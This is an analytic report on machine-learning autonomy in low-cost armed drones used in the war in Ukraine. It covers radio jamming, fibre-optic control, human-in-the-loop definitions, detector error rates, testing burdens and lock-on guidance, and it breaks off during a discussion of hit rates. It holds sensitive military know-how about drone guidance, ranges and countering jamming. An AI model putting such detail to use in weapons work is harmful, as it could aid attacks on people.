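# Machine learning autonomy in low-cost armed drones and human control over their use

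## What cheap armed drones are and where humans control them

Cheap armed drones are small uncrewed aircraft that carry explosives and cost from a few hundred to a few tens of thousands of dollars. Most destroy themselves when they hit a target. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led to their mass use, and most of the public evidence about them comes from that war. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army's research centre, draws on 38 interviews and puts Ukraine's 2025 output of the most common type at 4.5 million drones.

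A person usually flies the drone by radio and watches through its camera until impact. Small onboard computers can now steer without satellite navigation, recognise vehicles, follow a target through the last seconds of flight and, in a few reported cases, pick the target. How much control a person keeps depends on which of these tasks the computer does.

### Types, prices and ranges

The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, usually a four-rotor aircraft whose pilot wears goggles that show the view from its camera. Defence Blog's *What Ukraine’s drones really cost* gives a price of about $400. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s $500 Vyriy FPV drone just flew 110 km* (2026) gives $500 for a newer model. It puts the range at about 19 km for a basic drone and up to 70 km for more expensive ones. The 110 km in the title is a record, which the makers achieved by using a lighter warhead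 and a denser battery and adding a wing.

Fixed-wing aircraft fly further on the same energy, so armies also buy small aeroplane-shaped attack drones, which cost around $5,000 each according to Euromaidan Press. Larger one-way attack drones, such as the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, fly hundreds of kilometres to strike power stations and other fixed sites. Molloy puts the price of a Shahed-type drone at $35,000.

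A loitering munition flies to an area, circles while its operator or its software searches for a target, and then dives. Russia's Lancet-3, which it uses heavily against Ukrainian artillery, is the best-known example. The categories overlap (Molloy calls FPV drones "miniature loitering munitions"), but the timing of the target choice matters for human control. Planners can send a Shahed to coordinates they fixed before launch, while a crew that launches a loitering munition at an area leaves the target to be chosen during the flight, by a person or by software.

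### The radio link and how it fails

A piloted strike needs two radio signals, one carrying video from the drone to the pilot and the other carrying steering commands back. The pilot can't see where the drone is going if the video stops, and can't steer it if the commands stop.

Jamming disrupts the radio link with noise. The drone's receiver can pick out the pilot's commands only if they are strong enough relative to that noise, and in open air radio power falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 km from the drone and a jammer is 500 metres from it, the jammer is twenty times closer, so each watt it transmits arrives about 400 times stronger than a watt from the pilot. The jammer's advantage grows as a drone approaches a vehicle with a jammer on its roof.

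Terrain can break the radio link even when the enemy does nothing. FPV radios need a more or less clear line between the two antennas, and hills, buildings and woods block it. Jalopnik's *Why Cheap FPV Drones Aren't The Future Of Airpower* reports that Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak veteran who served in a Ukrainian FPV unit, found that one big tree could be enough to break the link. Flying high keeps the line clear, but a drone has to descend to hit something on the ground, so the link tends to be worst in the last seconds, when the pilot most needs the video.

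Engineers have responded to jamming with digital links that hop between frequencies, and some drones now connect through ordinary mobile phone networks. Losses were still heavy around the start of 2025. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, interviewed Ukrainian officers and manufacturers for *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which put the success rate of manually flown strikes at roughly 10 to 20 percent, with eight or nine drones used per target. It attributed the low rate to both jamming and unskilled pilots. At $400 to $500 per drone, each hit cost roughly $3,200 to $4,500.

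### Control through a fibre-optic cable

Fibre-optic drones avoid radio jamming by sending video and the pilot's commands through a bare glass fibre, about as thick as a hair, which unwinds from a spool on the drone as it flies. The pilot keeps a clear picture until impact and can fly down a stairwell or into a basement, where a radio-controlled drone would immediately lose its signal. Russia brought these drones to the front in 2023 or early 2024 (accounts differ), and Ukraine soon copied them. RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) describes Hezbollah adopting them too.

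*Drone shortages and severed links* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2026) reported that a spool of fibre-optic cable weighs more than a kilogram, which leaves less weight for the explosive charge or the battery. The fibre also snags. One of Molloy's interviewees described Russian drones slowing down among trees in the Kursk region to protect their cables, and Ukrainian soldiers shooting them down with shotguns. Most units worked at 15 to 25 km in January 2026. Some crews reach 40 to 50 km, and Molloy cites reports of Russian drones at 65 km. The spools are also hard to wind, and a crew may go out under fire to collect a batch of drones that don't work because their spools were badly wound. A Ukrainian officer told Ukrainska Pravda that fibre-optic drones made up no more than 15 percent of all drones along the line of contact.

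Cost now limits fibre-optic drones as well. 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber-Optic Cable* (2026) reports that the price of Chinese fibre rose from $2.33 a kilometre in 2025 to $5.83 in 2026, as data centres and armies competed for the same supply. It also quotes a Ukrainian soldier who used to pay $300 for a 50 km spool and now pays $2,500. That is far more than the price of the fibre alone, since 50 km at $5.83 a kilometre comes to about $290. Winding and scarcity may explain some of the gap, and one soldier's post is weak evidence for the rest, but both sets of figures show prices rising.

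Fibre-optic cable and onboard software are two ways to get a drone through the last stretch of its flight without a radio link. The Institute for the Study of War found in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) that Russia and Ukraine had both struggled to make machine vision work at the front in 2024 and early 2025, and had put their effort into fibre instead. Effort may now shift back toward onboard software. Roy Gardiner, an open-source intelligence analyst, told 404 Media that work on partial autonomy will speed up as fibre-optic drones become harder to get.

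### The steps of an attack

An attack follows the same steps with any of these aircraft. The drone flies to the area, where a person or software finds objects, identifies them and selects one. The drone then approaches and strikes it, and someone assesses the damage. Several aircraft can share these steps. For example, Russian crews use a ZALA reconnaissance drone to find a Ukrainian gun, a Lancet to approach and strike it, and the ZALA again to film the result.

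The table shows who or what performs each step in four arrangements. Lock-on guidance, in the third column, is software that follows a target a person has chosen and steers the drone into it.

| Step | Piloted FPV drone | FPV drone with lock-on guidance | Shahed-type drone on a programmed route | Russian swarm drone described in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the area | Pilot | Pilot | Autopilot | Software, using camera images of the terrain |
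| Find and identify objects | Pilot | Pilot | Planners, before launch | Software |
| Select one | Pilot | Pilot | Planners, before launch | Software |
| Approach | Pilot | Software | Autopilot | Software |
| Strike | Pilot | Software, on the pilot's choice | Autopilot | Software, with no operator's approval |
| Assess the result | People | People | People | Not reported |

The last column relies on ISW's summary of reports about a drone that Russia was still trying out in small groups, so it illustrates a possible arrangement but is weaker evidence of a working one. The other three columns describe arrangements in routine use. A Shahed-type drone flies itself for hours but does not select its target. An FPV drone with lock-on guidance may fly itself for only a few seconds, including the moment it strikes its target.

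Calling a drone "autonomous" therefore tells a reader very little unless the writer specifies which step is automated. CSIS found that Ukrainian sources often use the word for anything unmanned. The first fully unmanned operation of the war took place near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, when Ukrainian forces attacked with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People steered the machines by remote control.

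### In, on and out of the loop

Three common terms describe what control a person has between the selection of a target and the strike. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot strike a target until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the weapon strikes on its own unless a supervisor stops it. With a human out of the loop, no person can approve or stop the strike after launch.

A piloted FPV drone has a human in the loop. So does one with lock-on guidance, because the pilot approved that particular target, although a pilot who loses the link after the lock can no longer call off the strike. When a Shahed flies a programmed route with no link home, the human is out of the loop, even though people chose its target, perhaps days before. Losing the ability to intervene is different from letting the machine choose the target, but people arguing about drones often conflate the two.

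In practice, there is no sharp line between having a human "on" the loop and "out of" it. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, treats the difference as one of degree and gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its zone. A commander can switch the gun off but is hardly supervising each shot. The same is true of the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, which react much faster than the people watching them.

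The terms are also used inconsistently. The entry describes a self-aiming rifle as "on the loop" even though it fires only at a target a human has selected, which would be "in the loop" under the definitions above. CSIS applies "human-in-the-loop" to a practice in which operators can override autonomous functions, which is closer to "on the loop". A promise to keep a human in the loop is therefore unclear unless it specifies what the human approves and when.

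### Fixed rules and learned behaviour

One way for software to perform a step is to follow a rule that engineers have written. An autopilot, for example, compares the drone's heading with the direction of the next point on its route and turns the drone to close the gap. Iron Dome measures an incoming object's direction and speed by radar and uses them to determine whether to intercept it. An engineer can read such a rule and predict what it will do with a given measurement.

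An object detector is a program that marks objects in an image and gives each a class and a confidence score. It learns from pictures in which people have labelled tanks, trucks and other objects. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its output matches the labels, without anyone writing a description of what a tank looks like. What the program does with a new scene depends on the pictures used in training, and engineers cannot determine it by reading the code.

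Whether a weapon uses machine learning is a separate question from which steps of an attack a human controls. A landmine goes off when someone steps on its pressure plate, so no human selects the victim and no machine learning is involved. An FPV drone may use a learned program to stay on the target in the last few hundred metres even if its pilot makes every choice. It is now possible for cheap drones to use learned recognition to select targets. CSIS describes Ukrainian firms training small models on small sets of images so that they run on cheap chips, and selling them as modules that fit many airframes.

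### Why there is no agreed definition

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, but still disagree about what the term covers. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, sort the definitions into two families. On the "standard" view, an autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense uses this wording in Directive 3000.09, and the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch hold much the same view. This definition is broad enough to include landmines and missiles that home on radar, some of them decades old. Lundgren and Wood add that it would even cover a chatbot running an influence campaign, but that seems a stretch, since the US wording starts from "a weapon system" and few people would call a chatbot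 that.

"Demanding" definitions set a higher bar. British doctrine in 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Hardly any system could meet that test, and the same document said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. This is Lundgren and Wood's best example of a definition serving a political purpose. They also criticise the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, whose definition mentions weapons that change their own operating rules. They argue that no army could test such a weapon properly, so the definition settles in advance that every autonomous weapon is illegal. This objection is slightly overstated, because Taddeo and Blanchard wrote only that a weapon *may* have that ability.

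In September 2026 the CCW's expert group adopted wording by consensus that covers a combination of weapons and technological components, operating together, that can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. A draft in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) had required a "functionally integrated" combination, and the chair held that the new phrase about operating together means the same. Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), doubts this, because almost any sensor in a network of sensors and weapons might at some point supply data for an attack, and a government might then have to legally review that sensor as part of a weapon. Lundgren and Wood find the words about loss of life too loose as well, since a weapon built to hit only equipment can work as intended and still kill people with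 falling debris. The text is not yet binding, though states agreed in November to work towards an international agreement, as AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported.

The word "capable" in the September wording is awkward to apply to cheap drones. An FPV drone that can only lock on to a target its pilot has picked falls outside the wording. Read literally, though, the wording covers the same airframe fitted with a module that could pick targets itself, even if the pilot flies every mission by hand.

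## Learned recognition and flight control, and why their errors are hard to predict

### How an object detector works

To teach an object detector to locate and classify objects, people draw a box around each object in the training photographs and name its class. A small detector has a few million internal numbers that are adjusted during training. Once trained, it takes in a new image and outputs a list of boxes, each with a class, such as "truck", and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

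The score is not the probability that the box is right. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested detectors that search for missing people from drones. For each detector, they picked the score threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms on clear images. On the same set of images, the best threshold was 0.30 for one detector and 0.96 for another, so a score of 0.9 is well above the threshold for the first detector but below it for the second.

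The software discards every box that scores below the threshold. A lower threshold finds more of the real objects but raises more false alarms. Researchers measure these effects as recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision, the share of its detections that are right. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) tested two thresholds on aerial photographs of mountain search exercises, using YOLO11n, a popular small detector. The stricter threshold found 45.1 percent of the people, with 0.87 false alarms per image. The looser one found 53.1 percent, with almost twice as many false alarms, 1.68 per image.

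No threshold eliminates both false alarms and missed people, because the detector scores some rocks and bushes higher than some people. A false alarm makes a search team take a second look, but on a weapon that selects its own targets it can cause a strike. Whoever sets the threshold decides how much of that risk to accept, usually long before the flight.

### What a small onboard computer costs

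A low-cost drone can carry and power only a small computer, so its detector has to be small or work on small images. YOLO11n usually works on images 640 pixels wide. A 4K camera produces frames 3,840 pixels wide, and shrinking one to fit reduces a person 30 pixels long to 5 pixels. Cutting the frame into tiles and running the detector on each keeps the detail but multiplies the computing.

Venkat and Anjali measured this trade-off by filming from several heights as a person walked along a trail. The table shows how often the walker was among YOLO11n's 16 highest-scoring detections.

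| Height | Whole frame shrunk to 640 pixels | Whole frame shrunk to 1,280 pixels | 24 full-resolution tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 m | 1.8% | 89.0% | 91.7% |
| 60 m | 23.1% | 46.2% | 50.0% |
| 9 m | 69.2% | 17.3% | 3.8% |
| Computing per frame | 1 | 4 | 24 |

The setting that worked best at 117 m was almost useless at 9 m, probably because a nearby person at full resolution is far larger than the people in the training photographs. An attack drone descends through all these heights. Tiling is also slow. One pass took about 15 milliseconds on a desktop processor, so 24 passes would take about a third of a second, during which a drone at 100 km/h travels 10 metres. A drone's own computer would probably need longer.

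Shrinking the detector also reduces accuracy. Venkat and Anjali built one with only 46,000 parameters, against YOLO11n's 2.6 million, to run on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. It found 10.4 percent of people in thermal images, while YOLO11n, which does about eleven times as much arithmetic, found 54.5 percent. They also tried sending small image crops from YOLO11n to a larger model on the ground, which raised recall on the mountain photographs from 44.9 to 53.7 percent. Each drone must send about 2.5 megabits per second for this to work, so it depends on the radio link that onboard software is meant to replace.

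Even a small detector can do well at close range. Sarmah and Ranjan (2026), in *End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning*, report that their detector had a recall of only 41 percent on a standard set of drone images but found nearly everyone in flight tests at heights of 16 to 25 metres. The detector ran on video transmitted by the drone rather than on board. Range is a serious limit for FPV drones. A Ukrainian manufacturer cited by ISW said in May 2025 that the drones' cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres.

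### Detection when conditions change

Detectors work best on images like those in their training set. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used, such as fog, snow, a new landscape or a different camera height.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani measured how weather and light affect detectors. They trained three detectors of different designs on two public sets of aerial images, fixed each detector's threshold using clear images, and then edited the test images to imitate nine conditions at three strengths. The table gives recall at the greatest strength for one detector, YOLOv11.

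| Condition | High-altitude photographs | Lower-altitude drone video |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 77% | 89% |
| Rain | 6% | 86% |
| Motion blur | 0.3% | 48% |
| Smoke | 41% | 39% |
| Dust | 10% | 6% |
| Partial cover by water | 40% | 50% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% |

Simulated rain barely affected detection on one set of images but hid almost everyone on the other, probably because the streaks and blur grew with the size of the image while the people in both sets were about equally large in pixels. The results for smoke and dust are harder to explain. Both reduced contrast by nearly the same amount, so an engineer who knew only that would have predicted similar results, but on the drone video the detector had 39 percent recall in smoke and 6 percent in dust.

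In the low-light test, which simulated a dim dusk by cutting the light to about a twentieth of the original, all three detectors found nobody. The same YOLOv11 model found 2 of 759 people in 300 real night photographs, but these showed city streets, so darkness may not explain the whole failure. An operator gets no warning of such a failure, because the screen looks the same as when nobody is there. Sun glare instead raised one detector's false alarms on the drone video from 33 to 655. False alarms are the more dangerous error on an armed drone because they endanger anyone in the area marked as a target, whereas a missed target mostly wastes a sortie.

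These were edited photographs, with one condition applied at a time. The researchers, who work from a high school in the United States, published their code and all their results, so others can check them.

A detector's error rate can change with location even in good weather. Venkat and Anjali set YOLO11n's threshold at one mountain location to allow a chosen number of false alarms. At other locations, the same threshold produced 1.7 to 3.4 times that number. They also found that common tests don't reveal this problem. In one public set of thermal images, each of the 39 apparent recording sessions had supplied frames for both training and testing. When they kept whole sessions out of training, their own detector's recall fell from 32.7 to 12.3 percent. The comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that part of a published score can come from testing on scenes that were also in the detector's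 training data. They also describe a real search in which a detector with 84 percent recall on a standard test missed members of the search team and marked bushes, rocks and branches as people.

Clothing and movement may also matter. In Venkat and Anjali's footage from 60 metres up, a person who stayed still in earth-coloured clothes was among the top detections in at most 7.5 percent of samples. When the person wore a bright vest, the figure reached 100 percent at 90 metres. The footage can't show which factor mattered most, because it covers one person at one site, and pose, cover and height changed between clips. If the pattern holds more widely, a drone searching for people would most easily find those in bright clothes, who in a war zone are more likely to be civilians than soldiers.

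Research on military vehicles supports the same conclusion. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of detectors on 3,316 unpublished images from military sites in France and Norway. It mainly measured average precision, which combines precision and recall across all thresholds and is 100 percent for a perfect detector. On small objects seen from the air, less than about 32 pixels on a side, no detector scored above 10 percent. The measure was strict, so a detector that found a tank could still lose points if its box left out the gun barrel. None of the detectors had been trained on the military images, so the result shows how badly civilian training transfers, and military software could score higher.

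Better training data can close part of the gap. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 15 types of uncovered military vehicle and tested it on close-up ground photographs of camouflaged ones. The vehicles were still easy to spot, but the detector often confused one type with another. Adding training images with computer-generated camouflage raised average precision by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting. For multi-spectral covers, which hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor, the gain was only 4.4 points, even after the researchers tuned the image generator on real examples.

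Infrared cameras help in the dark, but shift remains a problem. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) describes large shifts both within and between datasets of infrared images taken from drones. Evidence on seasons is thin. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a study of cameras that watch for drones, found that existing image sets often lack bad weather and some seasons. *SULAND v2* (2026) reports that few studies of landmine detection from the air test detectors under shifted conditions. In war, the enemy also creates shift on purpose, with decoys and other deception.

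### Why most alarms can be wrong

When real targets are rare, most of a detector's detections can be wrong even if it performs exactly as it did in testing. Suppose a drone flies over 1,000 objects, of which 10 are military vehicles. Its detector finds 90 percent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 percent of everything else. It flags 9 military vehicles and about 20 of the 990 other objects, so only 9 of about 29 detections, or 31 percent, are correct.

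In general, if *p* is the share of objects that are real targets, *r* the recall and *f* the share of other objects that the detector wrongly flags, then

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Precision therefore depends on where the drone flies as well as on the software. Over a military column where 100 of the 1,000 objects are military vehicles, the same detector correctly marks 90 of them and wrongly marks 18 other objects, so its precision rises to 83 percent. A manufacturer's precision figure from a test range full of tanks is a poor guide to how the weapon would perform over a town.

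Distribution shift makes detections less likely to be right. If the false-alarm rate tripled at a new location, as it did in one of Venkat and Anjali's runs, the detector in the first example would flag about 59 harmless objects along with the 9 vehicles, and only 13 percent of its detections would be right. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more vehicles. If it cut recall to 60 percent and the false-alarm rate to 0.2 percent, the drone would flag 6 vehicles and 2 harmless objects, and would miss 4 vehicles.

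The effect of a false alarm depends on whether a person or software acts on it. A person who reviews all 29 detections can reject the 20 wrong ones, given enough time and a clear enough picture. Software that attacks the first object above the threshold does so without this review.

### How many tests a low failure rate requires

Testing can show that failures are rare, but it takes many trials. If a system fails once in 1,000 uses on average, its chance of completing *n* independent trials without failing is 0.999 to the power *n*, which falls below 5 percent at 2,995 trials. About 3,000 trials without a failure therefore support the claim, at 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one trial fails, supporting the same claim takes about 4,740 trials in total.

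A test with 3,000 trials would cost $1.5 million if each trial destroyed a $500 drone. Testing recognition on recorded video is much cheaper, but 3,000 frames from one flight are not 3,000 independent trials, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. A tester needs footage from different places and days, with different vehicles and backgrounds.

The result also applies only to the conditions tested. Three thousand trials in clear weather, for example, don't show how the system performs at dusk. Vinaykumar and Kamasani's experiment had 28 conditions for each detector and image set, including clear weather. Running 3,000 trials in each condition would take 84,000 trials, without covering combinations such as rain and darkness. Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high for weapons that armies use in such numbers, since a million uses would produce about 1,000 failures.

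A large training set can't replace these tests. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) discuss the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose recognition software reportedly learned from more than 800,000 frames. They calculate that this would amount to about four to nine hours of video, and question whether it is enough for a weapon meant to destroy vehicles and probably kill the people inside. The comparison with video is a little unfair, as they acknowledge, because developers may have chosen the frames for variety. But we can't tell from the number of frames how many different scenes they show, or how the missile performs in scenes they leave out.

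### A visual class does not settle legal status

In the base-rate example, every military vehicle counted as a correct detection, but the laws of war don't permit attacks on everything that looks military. Soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight are protected from attack, and military ambulances normally are too. A civilian truck can become a lawful target while it carries ammunition to the front, but an identical truck carrying food for civilians is not one.

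An object detector outputs only the classes in its training labels. Liezenga and colleagues had to merge tanks, armoured carriers, cars and vans into a single "vehicle" class, because their civilian training images had no military labels. Some of their detectors had learned from a civilian image set with separate classes for ambulances and hot-air balloons, which the researchers also merged into "vehicle". They accepted this for a research test and noted that a human operator would have to judge whether any detected vehicle was a threat.

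Finer classes would help only partly. The detector that Stein and colleagues trained can distinguish a Leopard 2 tank from a T-90, but a vehicle's type doesn't show who is driving it or whether the crew has surrendered, and both sides in Ukraine use Soviet-designed tanks. The drone video that Vinaykumar and Kamasani used contains actors pretending to be injured or lost, and the correct output for each of them is "person". The law protects people like these, but a detector that scored perfectly on those images would not distinguish them from anyone else.

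Developers could try to add classes such as "surrendering" or "wounded", but they would need many labelled examples of events that are rare, varied and often ambiguous even to people on the spot. Some of the facts that matter, such as what a truck is carrying or what its driver was doing an hour ago, are not in the image. More accurate recognition means that a drone mistakes fewer rocks for tanks, but it doesn't supply those missing facts.

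### Learned flight control in drone racing

Software can also learn to fly a drone instead of following an autopilot's written rules. In reinforcement learning, a program flies a simulated drone over and over, earns points for progress, loses points for crashes, and adjusts itself to score higher. The best public evidence about this method comes from civilian racing, where drones fly through a series of gates as fast as they can.

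In 2023 researchers at the University of Zurich presented Swift, the first autonomous drone to beat champion-level human pilots in head-to-head races. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) explains how it worked. Swift combined a stereo camera and motion sensors with a neural network that located the gates. A network trained by reinforcement learning then gave the same kind of thrust and rotation commands as a human pilot. Swift reached about 22 metres per second indoors, but the team had used an external motion-tracking system to train the part that corrected its position estimates.

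MonoRace, from Delft University of Technology, flew without external tracking and won an autonomous racing contest in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The organisers supplied the drones and the track and allowed only one camera and onboard motion sensors. One network picked out the gates in the camera image. The software combined the detected gates with a map of the track and a mathematical model of the drone to estimate where the drone was. A second network, with only three layers of 64 artificial neurons, turned that estimate into motor commands 500 times a second. During training, the team varied the simulated drone's properties, some by up to 50 percent, so that the network could control a real drone that didn't match the simulation.

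In a solo time trial, the MonoRace drone reached 100 km/h and completed two laps of an 11-gate track in as little as 16.56 seconds. Another entrant, described in *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), reached a top speed of 43.2 km/h in the same trial and still finished on the podium in several events. *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) reported that MonoRace beat three former world champions. The published results list no finishing time for any of the three in their races against MonoRace, and none for MonoRace in the final. MonoRace's best time was still faster than any of the humans' recorded times in the tournament, none of which was under 19 seconds.

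Bahnam and colleagues trained several flight controllers and found that the faster ones were generally less reliable. Their most reliable controller succeeded in 38 of 43 flights (88.4 percent), and they attribute most of its mishaps to hardware or development work. With so few flights, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 25 percent. Their simulator predicted lap times well but was worse at predicting crashes, because it did not accurately reproduce the errors sometimes made by the software that estimated position from camera images. Tests of the flight controller alone could not reveal the failures this software caused.

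Racing results show that a small learned controller can fly precisely with cheap sensors and cope with some conditions it was not designed for. MonoRace kept working when half its camera images were corrupted. But the software was given the size, shape and position of every gate before the start, and the gates did not move and were not concealed. It did not have to distinguish gates from other kinds of object. The same drone finished third of four in a race between autonomous drones because it had no means of avoiding collisions. Racing results are therefore evidence of how well a drone steers on a known course, but very weak evidence of how well it would choose a target in an unfamiliar place.

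### Retraining and updates

Developers respond to distribution shift by retraining on new images. ISW notes that drones with machine vision need people to modify and train their models for new or complex environments. At a front where weather, equipment and tactics keep changing, models may need frequent updates. Each update changes the program that earlier tests measured, and an update that improves performance in one condition can cause new errors in another.

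Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained their three detectors on darkened images after the low-light failure. Recall in the darkest test rose from zero to between 6 and 19 percent. One detector also improved slightly on average in the other 24 altered conditions. Another lost more than 3 percentage points of recall in 8 of them, and the third lost that much in 17 and also got worse in clear weather. On the real night photographs, the retrained YOLOv11 found 4 of 759 people instead of 2. Liezenga and colleagues also got mixed results on the military images when they retrained one detector on civilian drone photographs. Under a looser scoring rule, its average precision rose from 17.5 to 27.1 percent on images taken from the air but fell from 26.9 to 18.9 percent on images taken from the ground.

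Even repeating the same training can give a different result. Venkat and Anjali trained YOLO11n twice with the same recipe, the second time with newer software on another computer. At the same false-alarm target, the first version produced 1.70 false alarms per image at new locations and the second produced 0.87, about half as many, while recall fell from 52.6 to 45.1 percent. They did not isolate the cause, which could be the software, the hardware or randomness in training.

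A run of 3,000 successful trials is therefore evidence only about the version that flew them. After an update, engineers can quickly run the new version on stored images to check whether anything got worse. This is worth doing, but the images show the old conditions, and the update was a response to new ones. Legal weapons reviews that rely on the earlier tests also lose some of their support. Updates between missions are still easier to manage than the learning during use that Lundgren and Wood consider almost untestable, because developers can freeze each version and test it before it flies. But a unit that needs a new version every week has only a week to test each one. It can keep flying an older, well-tested model as conditions move away from its training data, or switch to a newer one that fits the conditions better but has had less testing.

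## Automatic guidance after a person has chosen the target

Lock-on guidance avoids much of the recognition problem, because the pilot has already found an object and decided to attack it. Errors can still occur after the lock, and by then the pilot may have no way to correct them.

### From the pilot's mark to the strike

CSIS describes a demonstration by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance modules for FPV drones. The pilot found a moving truck in an enlarged part of the video and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and the software took over the flying. One algorithm followed the truck from frame to frame, a neural network kept correcting the truck's outline, and another algorithm controlled the drone's flight. Such software steers by repeated small corrections, such as turning the drone left when the target moves left in the picture.

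This guidance runs on board the drone, so it continues if the radio link fails. It also avoids the delay in the link, which CSIS puts at two to three seconds. A vehicle moving at 80 km/h travels 44 to 67 metres in that time, so a pilot steering by delayed video aims at a place the vehicle has already left.

A video that Russian forces reportedly intercepted from a Ukrainian drone shows the same sequence in combat. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* relays an analysis of it by Defense Express, a Ukrainian defence outlet. The drone lost its signal several times on the way. Fifty-six seconds into the video, the screen showed that the drone was awaiting confirmation of a target. Six seconds later, the word "Aim" changed to "Attacking", and the drone flew at the locked point without further input.

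When the pilot locks the drone onto a target, the pilot has decided both what to attack and that the attack should go ahead. The software then controls only the flight to the target. If the software accepts a command to stop, the pilot can call off the attack until the link fails or until the last few seconds before impact, when a command would arrive too late.

It is unclear how much a pilot can do even with a working link. CSIS found that Ukrainian operators can generally override autonomous functions. But it says that with the VGI-9, one of the most widely used guidance systems, the pilot can only make small adjustments after the lock, such as aiming at a weaker part of a tank, and it does not mention a command to call off the strike.

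Ukraine's defence ministry, quoted by LB.ua (2026), wants every unmanned system at the front to have computer vision and AI, and stresses that the final decision remains with a human. With lock-on guidance, a human does choose the target but may be unable to change that decision a few seconds later, which the ministry's statement omits.

### Following a patch of image and recognising an object

The simplest way to follow a target is for the software to store the patch of the image that the pilot marked and look for the most similar patch in the next frame. This is roughly what CSIS's interviewees mean by "pixel lock". The software does not need to classify the object, so it would follow a haystack or a tank in the same way.

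This method can fail because the target's appearance keeps changing. A distant vehicle covers a few pixels and then grows until it fills the picture, so the software has to keep updating its stored patch. If a new patch includes some of the background, the software makes its next comparison against a slightly wrong image of the target. Smoke, shadow or a passing object can make this worse, and the software can start tracking something else.

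Other systems use an object detector to recognise what they follow. The software made by ZIR System, another Ukrainian company, has classes for infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks. According to CSIS, it detects and locks on to targets from 1 km away. Recognition can help the software find a vehicle again after a tree has hidden it, but if two trucks of the same type are on the road, it may find the wrong one.

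Recognition also changes the pilot's role. A pilot using a simple tracker has to find the object before marking it, whereas a detector can draw boxes around possible targets and let the pilot accept one, perhaps without seeing clearly what is inside it. Both arrangements have a human in the loop, but a pilot using a detector may contribute very little to identifying the target.

### The TFL-1 module in combat

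The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module is the best-documented deployed example. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* cites a report in the French newspaper Le Monde that the module guides a drone over the last 400 to 500 metres and that about 20 brigades use it. The module has a manual mode, an AI targeting mode and an enhanced neural-network mode for armoured vehicles. It costs $50 to $100, which Velhan puts at less than 10 percent of the price of a typical FPV drone, but it is 10 to 25 percent of the price of a drone that costs $400 to $500.

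Velhan reports two very different combat results. One frontline unit tried the module and hit its targets with all of its first ten drones, including some targets where the radio signal could not reach. It then ordered 30 more modules. The Nemesis brigade bought 100, and one of its pilots said that roughly half of the first 20 strikes succeeded.

Both samples are small. A system that hits 80 percent of the time would get ten hits in ten attempts about one time in nine, so the first result doesn't show that the module almost never misses. With 10 hits in 20, the true rate could plausibly be between about 27 and 73 percent. The two units may also have faced different targets, weather and jamming. An engineer quoted in the same report called reliable performance "extremely difficult", especially when the target is a soldier on foot and the drone lacks advanced optics.

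In Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding*, the commander of Ukraine's 58th Motorised Infantry Brigade also endorses the TFL-1, saying that the brigade's pilots have used it since March 2025 and that it is "truly effective". An experienced commander's opinion is some evidence, but this one includes no numbers and appeared in an announcement of the company's funding.

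### How much guidance improves hit rates

The clearest comparison comes from CSIS, whose interviewees put hit rates at 70 to 80 percent with automatic guidance and 10 to 20 percent with manual flight. CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, which fits a manual hit rate of about 20 percent. From 10 percent, the improvement would be seven- to eightfold. Highly skilled pilots typically reach 30 to 50 percent without guidance, so they would gain much less.

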